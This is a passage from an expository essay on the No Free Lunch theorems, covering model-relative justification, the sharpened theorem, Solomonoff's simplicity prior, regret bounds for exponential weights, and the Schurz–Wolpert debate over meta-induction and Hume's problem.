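Any learner can still be improved. Suppose one learner always predicts 1, and so succeeds on every stream that ends in unbroken 1s. To handle the alternating stream 0, 1, 0, 1, … as well, a combined learner can predict 1 until it makes a mistake, then follow the alternating pattern until it makes another, and keep switching in this way. If either rule eventually fits the stream for good, the combined learner makes only finitely many mistakes before it settles on a rule that works. It therefore succeeds wherever the original did and on the alternating stream too. Belot proves that the same method can add any countable list of streams to any learner's successes. No learner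 is the best, because each one fails on streams that a better learner could add. The results about evil twins and endless improvements both hold even when the learners and the streams must be computable.

This differs sharply from Wolpert's result, because under Belot's standard some learners are strictly better than others, and a learner can widen its range without losing any of its old successes. However, the standard is very lenient because a learner can make any finite number of mistakes without penalty, while someone who plays ten rounds with Bob cares about all ten.

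### Data alone, or data and a model

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, all these theorems concern *data-only* learners, which draw a conclusion from a training set alone. Many standard methods are instead *model-dependent*, meaning they also need a model containing the user's assumptions about the problem. A Bayesian method, for example, can't produce an answer until someone supplies a prior.

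*Empirical risk minimisation* is another example. The user supplies a set F of classifiers, and the method picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If F is finite and the *n* examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected risk of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best one in F by at most

√(ln |F| / 2*n*),

where |F| is the number of classifiers in F. With a thousand classifiers and ten thousand examples, the gap is less than two percentage points, whatever the distribution. Reversing the method, so that it picks the classifier with the most mistakes, brings it equally close to the worst classifier in F. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee, with the list of candidate methods as its model. If a researcher trains ten methods on half of ten thousand examples and uses the other half to choose among them, the expected risk of the choice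 is within about 1.5 percentage points of the best method's.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that such methods have a *model-relative* justification. Anyone with reason to believe that F contains a good classifier also has reason to use empirical risk minimisation with F, and no reason to use its opposite. The theorems still apply to a method with a fixed model, because the combination is a data-only learner with its own bias. But the same method can use a different model for the next problem.

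The guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's result that empirical risk minimisation and its opposite have the same average error, because nearly all labellings of a large set of cases look like coin tosses. Under such a labelling, every classifier in F is wrong about half the time, so the best and the worst have nearly the same error.

The two methods have the same average risk but perform very differently. Empirical risk minimisation comes within two percentage points of the best classifier, while its opposite comes within two points of the worst. The expected risk of empirical risk minimisation can therefore never be more than four points higher than its opposite's, but it can be almost a hundred points lower. Its rare large wins balance many tiny losses. Wolpert and Macready found the same kind of head-to-head asymmetry in search. Wolpert thought such asymmetries might justify rules of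 thumb such as cross-validation, and the bounds above come close to doing so for anyone who cares more about large losses than about a uniform average.

### What the guarantees leave open

The guarantees hold the true labelling fixed and average over the training sets that might have turned up. Wolpert objects that this is backwards, because a practitioner has one particular training set and doesn't know the true labelling. The decision should depend on the expected error given that training set, and calculating that error requires a prior over problems.

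Suppose a classifier from a small set F fits ten thousand training examples almost perfectly. Learning theory shows that such a fit would be very unlikely if the classifier were poor. But someone who began with a uniform prior would have to conclude that a poor classifier had fit the examples by luck, because under that prior the unseen labels are still coin tosses. Wolpert accordingly proved that a low training error, a large training set and an inflexible set of classifiers don't together make a low off-training-set error probable. Most people would take the good fit as evidence against the uniform prior, but they can do so only if they gave other priors some credence beforehand.

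The model also needs a justification of its own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and accept that the chain of justification leads back to the problem of induction, David Hume's question of what entitles anyone to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. They deny only that every inference rests on one grand assumption that nature is regular. Each inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can rest on different ones, and a scientist can usually examine a local assumption more easily than a claim about the whole universe. (Schurz looks for a justification that requires no assumption of this kind.)

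Sterkenburg and Grünwald's distinction between method and model also fits some methods badly, including deep learning, the method behind most current AI. The user supplies a neural network structure that could represent almost any continuous function, so the structure itself assumes very little. The useful bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data. As they admit, method and model are then hard to separate, and there is no clearly stated model to justify.

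### Giving the learner a model of Bob

The third step of the argument holds that a learner with no knowledge of particular partners has no reason to expect better than average results. A variant of the door game shows how model-dependent learning affects this step. Before each round, both players see a card drawn at random from a large deck of pictures. Bob chooses his door by a fixed private rule, such as "left for animals, right for everything else". Predicting Bob is now a classification problem, with the cards as cases and his doors as labels. Averaged over all the rules Bob could follow, every learner's accuracy on new cards is 50%.

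A programmer who knows nothing about Bob can still write a program that performs empirical risk minimisation on any list of rules. Someone else can then supply a list of rules that people might plausibly use. With a thousand rules, 346 rounds are enough to guarantee expected performance within ten percentage points of the best rule on the list, and with a million rules, 691 are enough. Squaring the length of the list only doubles the number of rounds, so the list can be very broad, and whoever writes it needs to know little about Bob.

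Ten rounds are too few for this. With a thousand possible rules, the guaranteed gap after ten rounds is 59 percentage points, which is too large to be useful, while with two rules it is 19. Knowledge that shortens the list therefore helps most when the players play few rounds together. The guarantee also requires Bob to keep the same rule, so it does not hold if he changes the rule in response to what the learner does.

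The third step is therefore correct about a learner whose list is arbitrary. The list may not have to describe Bob, his family or his town, because general facts about how people sort pictures could be enough, but some facts are necessary. If Bob had chosen a door for each of a million cards by tossing a coin, even the best rule on a list of a million rules would match his choices on at most about 50.3 per cent of the deck, on average.

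## When the assumption of equally likely problems holds

The original theorems average over every possible function or labelling, far more than anyone meets in practice. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved the *sharpened* NFL theorem, which uses one property of a smaller collection to determine whether all search methods still perform equally well on average over it.

A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if, for every function in the set, it also contains every function made by rearranging that function's values among the inputs. The theorem states that when the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods that never repeat a point perform equally by every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

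### A shuffled pack

Take three points, A, B and C, and the values 0 and 1. The functions with exactly one 1 (1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; and 0, 0, 1) form a set that is closed under permutation. If we add 0, 1, 1, the set is no longer closed, because 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 are missing. The four functions whose values never fall from A to B to C are not closed either, since they include 0, 0, 1 but not 1, 0, 0. On those four functions, one search method scored 1/2 and another scored 3/4.

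Searching a function from a closed set is like turning over cards from a shuffled pack laid face down, one at each point. The cards already turned over may reveal which pack is in use, and so which cards remain, but not where each remaining card lies. The next card is therefore a random draw from the rest, whichever point the searcher picks.

Methods do not all tie when the set is not closed. Suppose it contains a function *f* but lacks *g*, a rearrangement of *f*. One method visits all the points in a fixed order. Another visits them in the order that would make *g* produce the values that the first method finds on *f*. A method scores one point if it finds exactly that sequence of values and zero otherwise. The first method scores on *f*, but the second never scores, because it could do so only on *g*, which is not in the set.

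That scoring rule is artificial, and the "only if" half of the theorem depends on allowing such rules. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, point out that under a particular measure, methods can also tie on sets that are not closed. For example, on the set containing only 0, 1, 1, every method finds a 1 within two tries. Without closure, methods can differ, but the difference may not matter.

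### How few sets qualify

Igel and Toussaint give a formula for the number of closed sets. Functions with the same values in different arrangements form a group, and a closed set must contain all of a group or none of it. With three points and two values, there are four groups (no 1s, one, two or three), so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets. The eight functions form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets, of which about 6 per cent are closed. With *n* points and *k* values, the number of groups is the binomial coefficient (*n* + *k* − 1 choose *n*), which grows much more slowly than the number of functions, *k*ⁿ.

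| Points | Values | Functions | Groups | Closed sets | Share of all non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 1 in 17 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 5 | 31 | 1 in 2,114 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 131,200 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 6 | 63 | 1 in 68 million |

For ten machine settings with ten possible results, the share is a decimal with about three billion zeros before the first other digit.

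We can conclude little about real problems from these numbers. McDermott (2019) objects in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* that nobody draws a set of problems at random from all possible sets. Such a draw would be equally unlikely to produce any particular set that researchers care about, whether or not it was closed.

Igel and Toussaint give a better argument, based on the structure of real problems. In most applications, some points are neighbours, and the values at neighbouring points can differ only by a limited amount. For example, in a collection of hourly temperature records, the temperature might never change by as much as 20 degrees within an hour, even though some records vary by more than 20 degrees over a day. Rearranging one of those records can put its hottest hour next to its coldest, which produces a record outside the collection,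 so the collection is not closed. A limit on the number of local minima has the same effect if some rearrangement of the values would exceed it.

McDermott gives an example from the travelling salesman problem. On a map of six cities, the best round trip has length 6, the worst has length 32, and six small variations on the best trip each have length 8. If the lengths of the best and worst trips are swapped and the others stay the same, no table of distances can produce the result. Each of the six roads in the formerly best trip, which now has length 32, also appears in four of the six variations. The variations would therefore have a combined length of at least 4 × 32 = 128, but their lengths add up to only 48. So travelling salesman problems of this size are not closed under permutation.

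McDermott concludes that generic methods such as hill climbing are already specialised. They suit problems in which neighbouring points have similar values, which occur in many fields. Researchers found these methods partly by trial and error, and many could not state the property that made a method work. The theorem is even consistent with one method beating random search on every problem that arises in practice, although McDermott thinks this unlikely. The knowledge required by the fourth step of the argument could therefore be very general.

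### Unequal probabilities

The sharpened theorem still assumes that all functions in the set are equally likely. Igel and Toussaint removed this restriction. They proved that all search methods perform equally well on average under a prior P(*f*) if and only if functions with the same values in different arrangements always have the same probability. Functions that differ in more than the arrangement of their values can have different probabilities.

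For three points A, B and C, suppose the function with no 1s has a probability of 40 per cent, each function with one 1 has 10 per cent, each function with two has 5 per cent, and the function with three has 15 per cent. This prior is far from uniform, yet every method that tries two different points has a 50 per cent chance of finding a 1. If the whole 30 per cent for functions with one 1 went to the function that is 1 only at A, a method that started at A would do better than one that tried only B and C.

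Igel and Toussaint add that a randomly chosen prior has zero probability of meeting their condition. McDermott's objection applies here too, since the real prior isn't chosen at random. The condition is more useful for testing a particular prior.

A tie between learners requires a stronger condition than a tie between search methods. Suppose a function is either all 0s or all 1s, with even odds, as when Bob always picks the same door. Each of these two functions is a group by itself, so all search methods tie. But a learner that has seen one value can predict all the others correctly. Learners all tie on every possible training set only if all labellings are equally likely. When a training set leaves out just one case, a tie requires the two labellings that differ only on that case to have the same probability, and changing one label at a time leads from any labelling to any other.

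### What a uniform prior assumes

A uniform prior implies some very confident beliefs, even though it looks like a modest choice when you know nothing. Someone who treats all labellings of 10,000 yes-or-no cases as equally likely must be about 95 per cent sure, before seeing any case, that between 49 and 51 per cent of the answers are "yes". They must also be certain that the first 9,999 answers carry no information about the last.

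In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use the colour of the sky to illustrate the problem. Even if people have recorded a blue sky for a thousand years, a uniform prior over sequences of colours makes green just as likely as blue tomorrow.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a numerical example. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them return each possible value at 0. One function that fits is the remainder when *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 is divided by 19, which returns 9 for 0. A uniform prior therefore gives no reason to prefer 0 to 9.

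The past is uninformative under this prior because almost no function has a pattern. A pattern makes a shorter description possible, and there are too few short descriptions for most functions to have one. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ computer programs of *n* − 20 bits or fewer, so at most about one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself.

Labels in real data are far from uniformly random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* by using neural networks to compress the labels of data sets. A trained network gives each possible label a probability, and a standard coding method can store a label in few bits if the network gave it a high probability. For two well-known image collections and most of the tables they tried, the coded labels, the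 compressed network and the decoding program together took far fewer bits than a plain list of the labels. Such compression would be almost impossible if the labels were uniformly random.

### Wolpert's reply

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* uses the uniform distribution over problems as a tool for comparing methods. Wolpert never claimed that real problems are uniformly distributed. He argues that evidence against uniformity does not establish "anything whatsoever about what search algorithm to use", since a non-uniform prior could favour any method.

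A theorem also supports this reply. If one method beats another over some set of priors, it must lose to it by the same total amount over all the remaining priors. The proof uses a symmetry that Wolpert and Macready had already pointed out, which is that every function has the same probability when that probability is averaged evenly over all priors.

That symmetry is also a weakness in the reply, because an even average over priors is the uniform prior in another form. Someone who rejects the uniform prior because of the blue sky has the same reason to reject the even average. Wolpert's challenge still holds, though, because showing that the uniform prior is wrong doesn't identify the right one, and a method is justified only by a prior that suits it. Critics therefore have to propose a prior and defend it.

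### One prior for every kind of pattern

The best-known proposal is to favour whatever a short computer program can produce. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, while the shortest program for the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results. The complexity of a function or labelling is the complexity of its list of values.

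Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a prior in 1964. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and feed it coin tosses as if they were a program. *Solomonoff's prior* for a string *x* is the probability that the output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*),

where the sum runs over the shortest inputs *p* that make the computer print *x*, meaning that no shorter beginning of *p* would be enough. A particular 20-bit program comes up about once in a million attempts, and a particular 30-bit program about once in a billion. Strings with short programs therefore get much higher probabilities, but every string gets some. The prior formalises *Occam's razor*, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. It favours no subject matter, because any regularity that a program can express counts as a pattern.

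Predicting with this prior means mixing the forecasts of all possible programs, giving more weight to those that have done well. Suppose a predictor loses log₂(1/*q*) bits when it gave probability *q* to what happened, so that a fifty-fifty forecast loses one bit and a forecast that was certain and correct loses none. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any program in it by at most log₂(1/*w*), where *w* is the program's initial weight. If *w* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is at most 100 bits. That is negligible over a million predictions, but the guarantee is useless over ten, because fifty-fifty forecasts would lose only ten bits in total.

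### Classification with the simplest rule

Lattimore and Hutter apply the prior to learning from labelled examples. They first show that learners no longer all perform equally under it. If there are enough cases and all but a fixed number have known labels, some learner has an expected error below 1/2. The learner they construct answers 1 if every known label is 1. The rule "everything is 1" has such a short program that its probability stays above a fixed level however many cases there are, while the probability of the other labellings that fit the known labels shrinks towards zero. They call this result "unfortunately extremely weak", since the gain could be tiny.

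They then propose a stronger learner, which picks the simplest labelling that agrees with the known labels. Its error on the remaining cases is at most roughly

2 × complexity of the true labelling ÷ number of labelled cases,

when only a small share of the cases have labels and the cases themselves are easy to describe. Suppose 100,000 of a million cases have labels, and a 1,000-bit program can produce the true labelling. The learner is then wrong on about 2 per cent of the rest at most. If the shortest program has 100,000 bits, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing.

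Even in a simple world, a learner that prefers simple labellings needs a broad sample of labelled cases. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the cases are the sixteen strings of four bits in numerical order, and the correct label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight labels sees eight 0s. The simplest labelling that fits is all 0s, which is wrong for every remaining case. If coin tosses decide which labels the learner sees, it will very probably find the right rule. With only sixteen cases, the result also depends on the computer that defines complexity, so Lattimore and Hutter suggest imagining more than a thousand.

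### Simple functions that are hard to search

Simplicity helps much less in search. Everitt and colleagues study a prior that gives each function a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the function's complexity. They show that search methods no longer perform equally well on average once the search space is large enough. For example, a function that is 0 everywhere except for a 1 at the first point has a very short description. If the 1 is instead at an arbitrary point among billions, the description also has to specify that point's position, which makes it longer. The two functions have the same values in different arrangements but different probabilities, so Igel and Toussaint's condition fails.

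The same functions also limit how much any method can gain. Everitt and colleagues call them *needle-in-a-haystack* functions. In a space of a million points, specifying the needle's position takes only 20 bits, so even the most complex of these functions is quite simple. Yet finding a 0 rules out only the point just tried. If all positions are equally likely, any method needs half a million tries on average.

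The simplicity prior gives these functions at least some fixed share of its probability, however large the space. The average number of tries needed to find the highest value therefore grows in proportion to the number of points for every method, including those that no computer could run. If the share were one in a thousand, searching a space of a billion points would take at least 500,000 tries on average.

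Everitt and colleagues prove a more general result for methods that a computer can run. A short program can simulate a given method on every function and output the function on which the method does worst. That function is nearly as simple as the method, so its probability under the prior can't be negligible. For a method with a 100-bit description, however, the resulting lower bound is only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the search space, so one method could still be vastly faster than another. Everitt and colleagues say the bound is mainly of theoretical importance.

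Prediction and search are scored differently. Someone predicting a needle function can say 0 every time and be wrong only once, but a searcher gets no credit for finding zeros. McDermott describes a related trap, made by swapping the highest and lowest values of a function that suits hill climbing. The new function is almost as simple as the original, but a method that heads for the worst points now does well.

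### Neural networks and simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues argue that ordinary neural networks already favor simple patterns too, and that this is why one kind of network works on so many problems. In one experiment they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The arrangement of the pixels meant nothing, yet the networks predicted new cases well. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of that performance.

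In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*, and measured each sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences a higher probability than smaller versions did.

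GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained versions of an earlier model, GPT-2, with random weights. When these models generated ten-symbol strings using only two distinct symbols, strings that repeat a short unit came up far more often than they would by chance. This is better evidence of a built-in bias, but it concerns only repetition, which is a small part of what a program can express. The researchers also note that networks of this type do a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from carrying out many simple algorithms.

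They conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions about how to build models. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that one broad bias suits many of the data sets people choose to study. This is enough to refute the argument that the theorems show each subject needs its own learning method. But learners still need a bias, and we can infer little from the evidence about problems that people avoid because no method has worked on them.

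### Which computer?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching from one to another changes complexities by at most a constant. Sterkenburg's (2026) survey, *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that this standard answer doesn't settle the matter, because the constant has no upper limit over all pairs of computers. For any finite string, someone can choose two computers whose priors give it probabilities that differ by any factor. A computer built for the purpose could give the odd cubic a one-bit program and the obvious rule a very long one.

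Ebtekar and colleagues respond by making the prior depend on what an observer has available, which they call an *information vantage point*. They give the computer a second input that contains everything the observer can look up. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command, so the play is simple from that vantage point. The second input also includes any better programming language the observer has, which makes the choice of the original computer matter less.

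They then prove that another predictor can beat this one by at most the number of bits of information its code contains about the data beyond what the observer already has, plus a constant. A program that predicted Bob's doors much better would therefore have to contain information about his choices that was missing from the second input. If that input already held everything known about people in general, the missing information would have to be about Bob in particular. This is close to the fourth step of the argument, but it applies only to differences larger than the constant, and ten rounds may be too few to produce one.

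The response also makes the prior depend on the observer's library, so two observers with different libraries have different priors and neither is mistaken. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it means giving up the original hope for a single measure of simplicity that held for everyone.

### A prior that no computer can use

No program can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually produce more output and which will run forever without producing any, and no general procedure can determine this. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor, whatever its prior, can succeed on every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because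 this procedure is itself a program, but the predictor never learns it.

Many supporters treat the prior as an ideal that practical methods can approach, but Sterkenburg argues that this ideal gives little guidance. An approximation that a computer can run loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, its success on every computable sequence. And for any practical method, however poor, one can define a general-purpose computer that makes the method count as an approximation. Saying that neural networks approximate Solomonoff's method therefore means little without specifying the computer and the measure of closeness.

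*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors whose probabilities are close to Solomonoff's on average. Their worst-case error on a particular source of data can still grow in proportion to 2ᴷ, where *K* is the source's complexity, so each additional bit of complexity can double the error. Errors on complex sources barely affect the average because Solomonoff's prior gives those sources so little weight.

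### Assumed or earned

Wolpert comments that Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular prior and then show that methods differ under it, which is consistent with the theorems. Lattimore and Hutter don't really disagree, since they accept that simplicity is a bias towards certain problems. They defend this bias as universal because it favours no style of pattern over another.

Ebtekar and colleagues, who support Solomonoff's approach, prove that experience alone cannot justify the bias toward simple rules, however often such rules have worked. A lifetime of problems can be treated as one large problem, in which each successive problem is one case. If all possible lifetimes are equally likely, then complete knowledge of the first thousand problems gives no information about the next one.

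The same limit applies to evolution. In one thought experiment, an infinite population of creatures is born, each with a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Every day brings one input, and the creatures that respond wrongly die. After three days, all the survivors have been right three times. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of them will survive a new input on the fourth day. Selection produces creatures that cope with new situations only if the starting population already favoured some functions. The suggested source of that bias on the real Earth is chemistry, because simple mechanisms form by chance more often than complicated ones.

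McDermott tries to justify the bias from the existence of observers. Organisms can evolve only where the past is some guide to the future, so any observer must live in a world with usable structure. This explains why the world has been orderly so far. It gives less reason to expect order tomorrow, because a world whose regularities ended tonight would contain the same observers today. The argument also supports only the assumption that the world has some structure, which is much weaker than assuming Solomonoff's particular prior.

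Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains even the prior's theoretical success. The predictor learns every computable sequence because it gives some weight to every candidate, and it would still learn them if some long programs received more weight than some short ones. The weights affect how soon it learns, but practical users need the most help with this, and it is also where the choice of computer matters most. On this view, researchers should instead find out what bias a given learner has and which problems that bias suits. Ebtekar and colleagues also accept that every learner needs a bias from outside its data, but they regard short programs, with length measured from the learner's own point of view, as the only known principled source of one.

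## Guarantees that need no assumption about the world

Every learner discussed so far has needed a prior, a list of rules or some other bias to have any claim to success. One family of methods, which combine the forecasts of several predictors, seems to be an exception. These methods provably do almost as well as the best of those predictors on every possible sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof requires no prior and no assumption that the future resembles the past.

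### External regret

Suppose a learner in the door game has a pool of predictors, each of which predicts which door Bob will pick next. After each round the learner sees Bob's door and so knows which predictors were right. *External regret* is how much better the best fixed choice would have done if others had acted exactly as they did. Here a fixed choice means following the same predictor in every round, so the learner's external regret is the number of errors it made minus the number made by the best predictor in the pool.

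A learner that tries to keep regret low by following whichever predictor has the best record so far can miss every round. Suppose the pool contains only "always left" and "always right", and the learner goes left when they are tied. Bob alternates, starting on the right. The learner goes left in the first round and misses. "Always right" is now ahead, so the learner goes right in the second round, but Bob goes left. The predictors are tied again, and the pattern repeats. After ten rounds, each predictor has been right five times and the learner has no points.

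### Exponential weights

The learner fails because a tiny lead changes its choice completely. The *exponential weights* algorithm responds to a lead gradually. For N predictors and T rounds, it works as follows:

1. Give every predictor a weight of 1, and set the learning rate η to √(8 ln N / T).
2. In each round, add up the weights of the predictors that name the left door, and go left with a probability equal to their share of the total weight. Otherwise go right.
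3. Once Bob's door is known, multiply the weight of every predictor that was wrong by e^(−η), and leave the other weights alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last round.

On any sequence of doors, the learner's expected number of errors exceeds the best predictor's by at most

√((T/2) ln N).

With 10 predictors and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so each error cuts a predictor's weight by about 13 per cent. A predictor with 40 fewer errors than another has about 228 times its weight. The learner's expected number of errors exceeds the best predictor's by at most √(500 × 2.303), or about 34, which is 0.034 a round. If the best predictor is wrong 100 times, the learner's expected number of errors is at most 134.

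The proof follows the total weight of the pool. Let L be the best predictor's number of errors and E the learner's expected number.

1. *The total can't fall too far.* It always includes the best predictor's weight, so it ends at e^(−ηL) or more.
2. *The learner's errors make it fall.* If the learner has a probability *p* of being wrong in some round, then predictors holding a share *p* of the weight are wrong. The total is multiplied by 1 − *p* + *p*e^(−η), which is never more than e^(−ηp + η²/8).
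3. *Combine the two.* The total starts at N, so e^(−ηL) is at most N × e^(−ηE + Tη²/8). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives E − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

With a higher learning rate, the learner abandons bad predictors sooner, which reduces the first term, but it also reacts more to luck, which increases the second. The rate in step 1 of the algorithm makes the two terms equal, at about 17 errors each in the example.

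The algorithm needs to know the number of rounds, T, in advance. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, gives a bound for a version that doesn't, because it resets the learning rate as the rounds go by. For 10 predictors and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 68 errors, double the guaranteed gap when T is known.

The bound grows slowly as predictors are added. With a million predictors instead of ten, the bound for 1,000 rounds rises only from 34 to 83. Dividing the bound by T gives √(ln N / 2T), the same expression as in the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation. Unlike that guarantee, which required Bob to keep to one rule, this one still holds if he changes his rule halfway through, although even the best single predictor may then predict poorly.

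The bound on Solomonoff's mixture is the same kind of guarantee, with a different way of scoring forecasts. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. If ten predictors start with equal weights, the mixture gives any sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the best predictor gives it. Its total loss therefore exceeds the best predictor's by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, however long the sequence is.

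### Why the theorems still hold

The guarantee compares the learner only with the predictors in its pool, and in a world without patterns none of them is any good. Suppose Bob tosses a fair coin 1,000 times. Each predictor is wrong about 500 times. If there are ten predictors and their forecasts are unrelated, the luckiest will be wrong about 476 times on average. The learner will average 500 errors, which is no better than chance but still meets the guarantee, because it is 24 more than the luckiest predictor makes and the bound is 34.

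The learner does much better when one of the predictors fits Bob well, but this happens on very few of the possible sequences. Fewer than one sequence in 10¹⁶⁰ is predicted with 100 errors or fewer by at least one of ten given predictors, so a uniform average over all sequences gives these cases almost no weight.

If the pool contains a predictor and its exact opposite, one of the two is right at least half the time. The learner's expected number of errors in 1,000 rounds is therefore never more than 534, and it can be as low as 34. Tossing a coin gives an expected 500 errors on every sequence. The learner also averages exactly 500 over all sequences, because its slightly worse results on many sequences cancel out its far better results on a few. Similarly, empirical risk minimisation does slightly worse than its opposite in many cases and far better in a few.

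Schurz and Thorn (2017), in *A Priori Advantages of Meta-Induction and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, measured this pattern on all 1,048,576 sequences of twenty 0s and 1s. Forecasts could be any number from 0 to 1, and a forecast of 0.7 scored 0.7 points if the next event was a 1 and 0.3 if it was a 0. One predictor forecast whichever event had been more common so far, another forecast the less common event, and a third always forecast one-half. Two methods used these predictors' forecasts. The first imitated the best predictor so far. The second, *regret weighting*, is related to exponential weights. It weights each predictor by how far its score is ahead of the learner's and ignores predictors that trail the learner.

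| Method | Sequences scoring below 8 | Sequences scoring above 14 | Average, all sequences equally likely | Average, all proportions of 1s equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common event | 13.7% | 2.6% | 10 | 13.3 |
| Less common event | 14.9% | 0.5% | 10 | 6.7 |
| Always one-half | 0% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Imitate the best | 13.2% | 2.2% | 10 | 12.7 |
| Regret weighting | 0% | 2.3% | 10 | 12.7 |

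Every method averages 10 points out of 20, as the NFL theorem requires. Regret weighting scores less than the constant one-half on about 60 per cent of sequences, but never more than two points less. On the other 40 per cent it scores more, by over nine points in the best cases. The shortfall stays small because one of the predictors in the pool can't score below 10. The general bound for regret weighting allows a shortfall of 7.7 points, so the method did much better than its guarantee in this short game.

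The last column uses a different prior, under which every proportion of 1s is equally likely. The single sequence of twenty 1s is then as probable as all 184,756 sequences with ten 1s combined. Patterns become common, so the methods that look for them do better than the others.

### Schurz's answer to Hume

Hume's problem is that past success can't justify induction, because expecting past success to continue is itself an induction. Someone who always bets against past patterns could defend the practice with similarly circular reasoning. Such bets have failed so far, so by the bettor's own rule they should now succeed.

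Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher in Düsseldorf, thinks that regret bounds offer a way out. *Meta-induction* is his name for predicting by the predictors' past success, as exponential weights does. The argument in Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, can be set out in three steps:

1. In every possible world, meta-induction does at least as well in the long run as every method accessible to it. A method is accessible if the meta-inductivist can see its forecasts and keep a record of how they turned out.
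2. So far, ordinary inductive methods have had a much better record than rivals such as astrology and divination.
3. Meta-induction therefore favours ordinary induction for now.

The first step is mathematics and the second is observation, so neither assumes that the future will resemble the past. The argument shows only that relying on induction is the best available policy, even if every available policy, including induction, is about to fail. If a real clairvoyant appeared, a learner using meta-induction would soon start following the clairvoyant's predictions.

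Schurz also explains the apparent conflict with the NFL theorem. If all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, with probability 1 every method is right half the time in the long run. The sequences on which meta-induction outdoes another method have a total probability of zero, so they can't affect the average. But there are infinitely many of them, and they are the only ones on which an intelligent method could do better than guessing. Schurz and Thorn conclude that a reasonable prior should give these sequences a probability above zero.

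### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that the regret bounds are valid but not that they solve Hume's problem. The NFL theorems compare two methods' average results, but do not determine how their errors are related on individual sequences. A meta-inductive method's errors are tied to those of the predictors in its pool, because whenever one of them does very well, so does the method. Its advantage is therefore another example of the head-to-head asymmetries that Wolpert and Macready found in search.

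Wolpert and Schurz more or less agree on this point. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) accepts that head-to-head asymmetries come close to his own account of why meta-induction is useful in short games. The two disagree about whether such an asymmetry is a reason to use a method. Wolpert replies that it isn't under conventional Bayesian decision theory, and that Schurz's claim rests on "subtle and rich but ultimately flawed reasoning". A Bayesian picks the method with the highest expected score under a prior, regardless of how evenly the wins and losses are spread.

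That answer is right for someone who has a prior and cares only about the expected score. But even someone who believes in the uniform prior loses nothing by using exponential weights, since all methods tie under that prior. People who have no settled prior, or who could survive many small losses but not a large one, have good reason to want a low maximum regret. Schurz relies on the same two considerations for short games, that a method should do well where there are patterns and avoid heavy losses where there are none.

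Wolpert also objects to the claim that meta-induction succeeds if any method does. Under some priors, choosing the candidate with the worst record does better than tossing a coin, and choosing the one with the best record does worse. Schurz calls this "certainly correct" but replies that the worst-record method has to be outside the pool for the objection to work. Once a meta-inductivist can see that method's forecasts, it becomes another candidate in the pool, and the meta-inductivist's success approaches its success. This reply defends the theorem, but it also shows how much the guarantee depends on which methods are in the pool.

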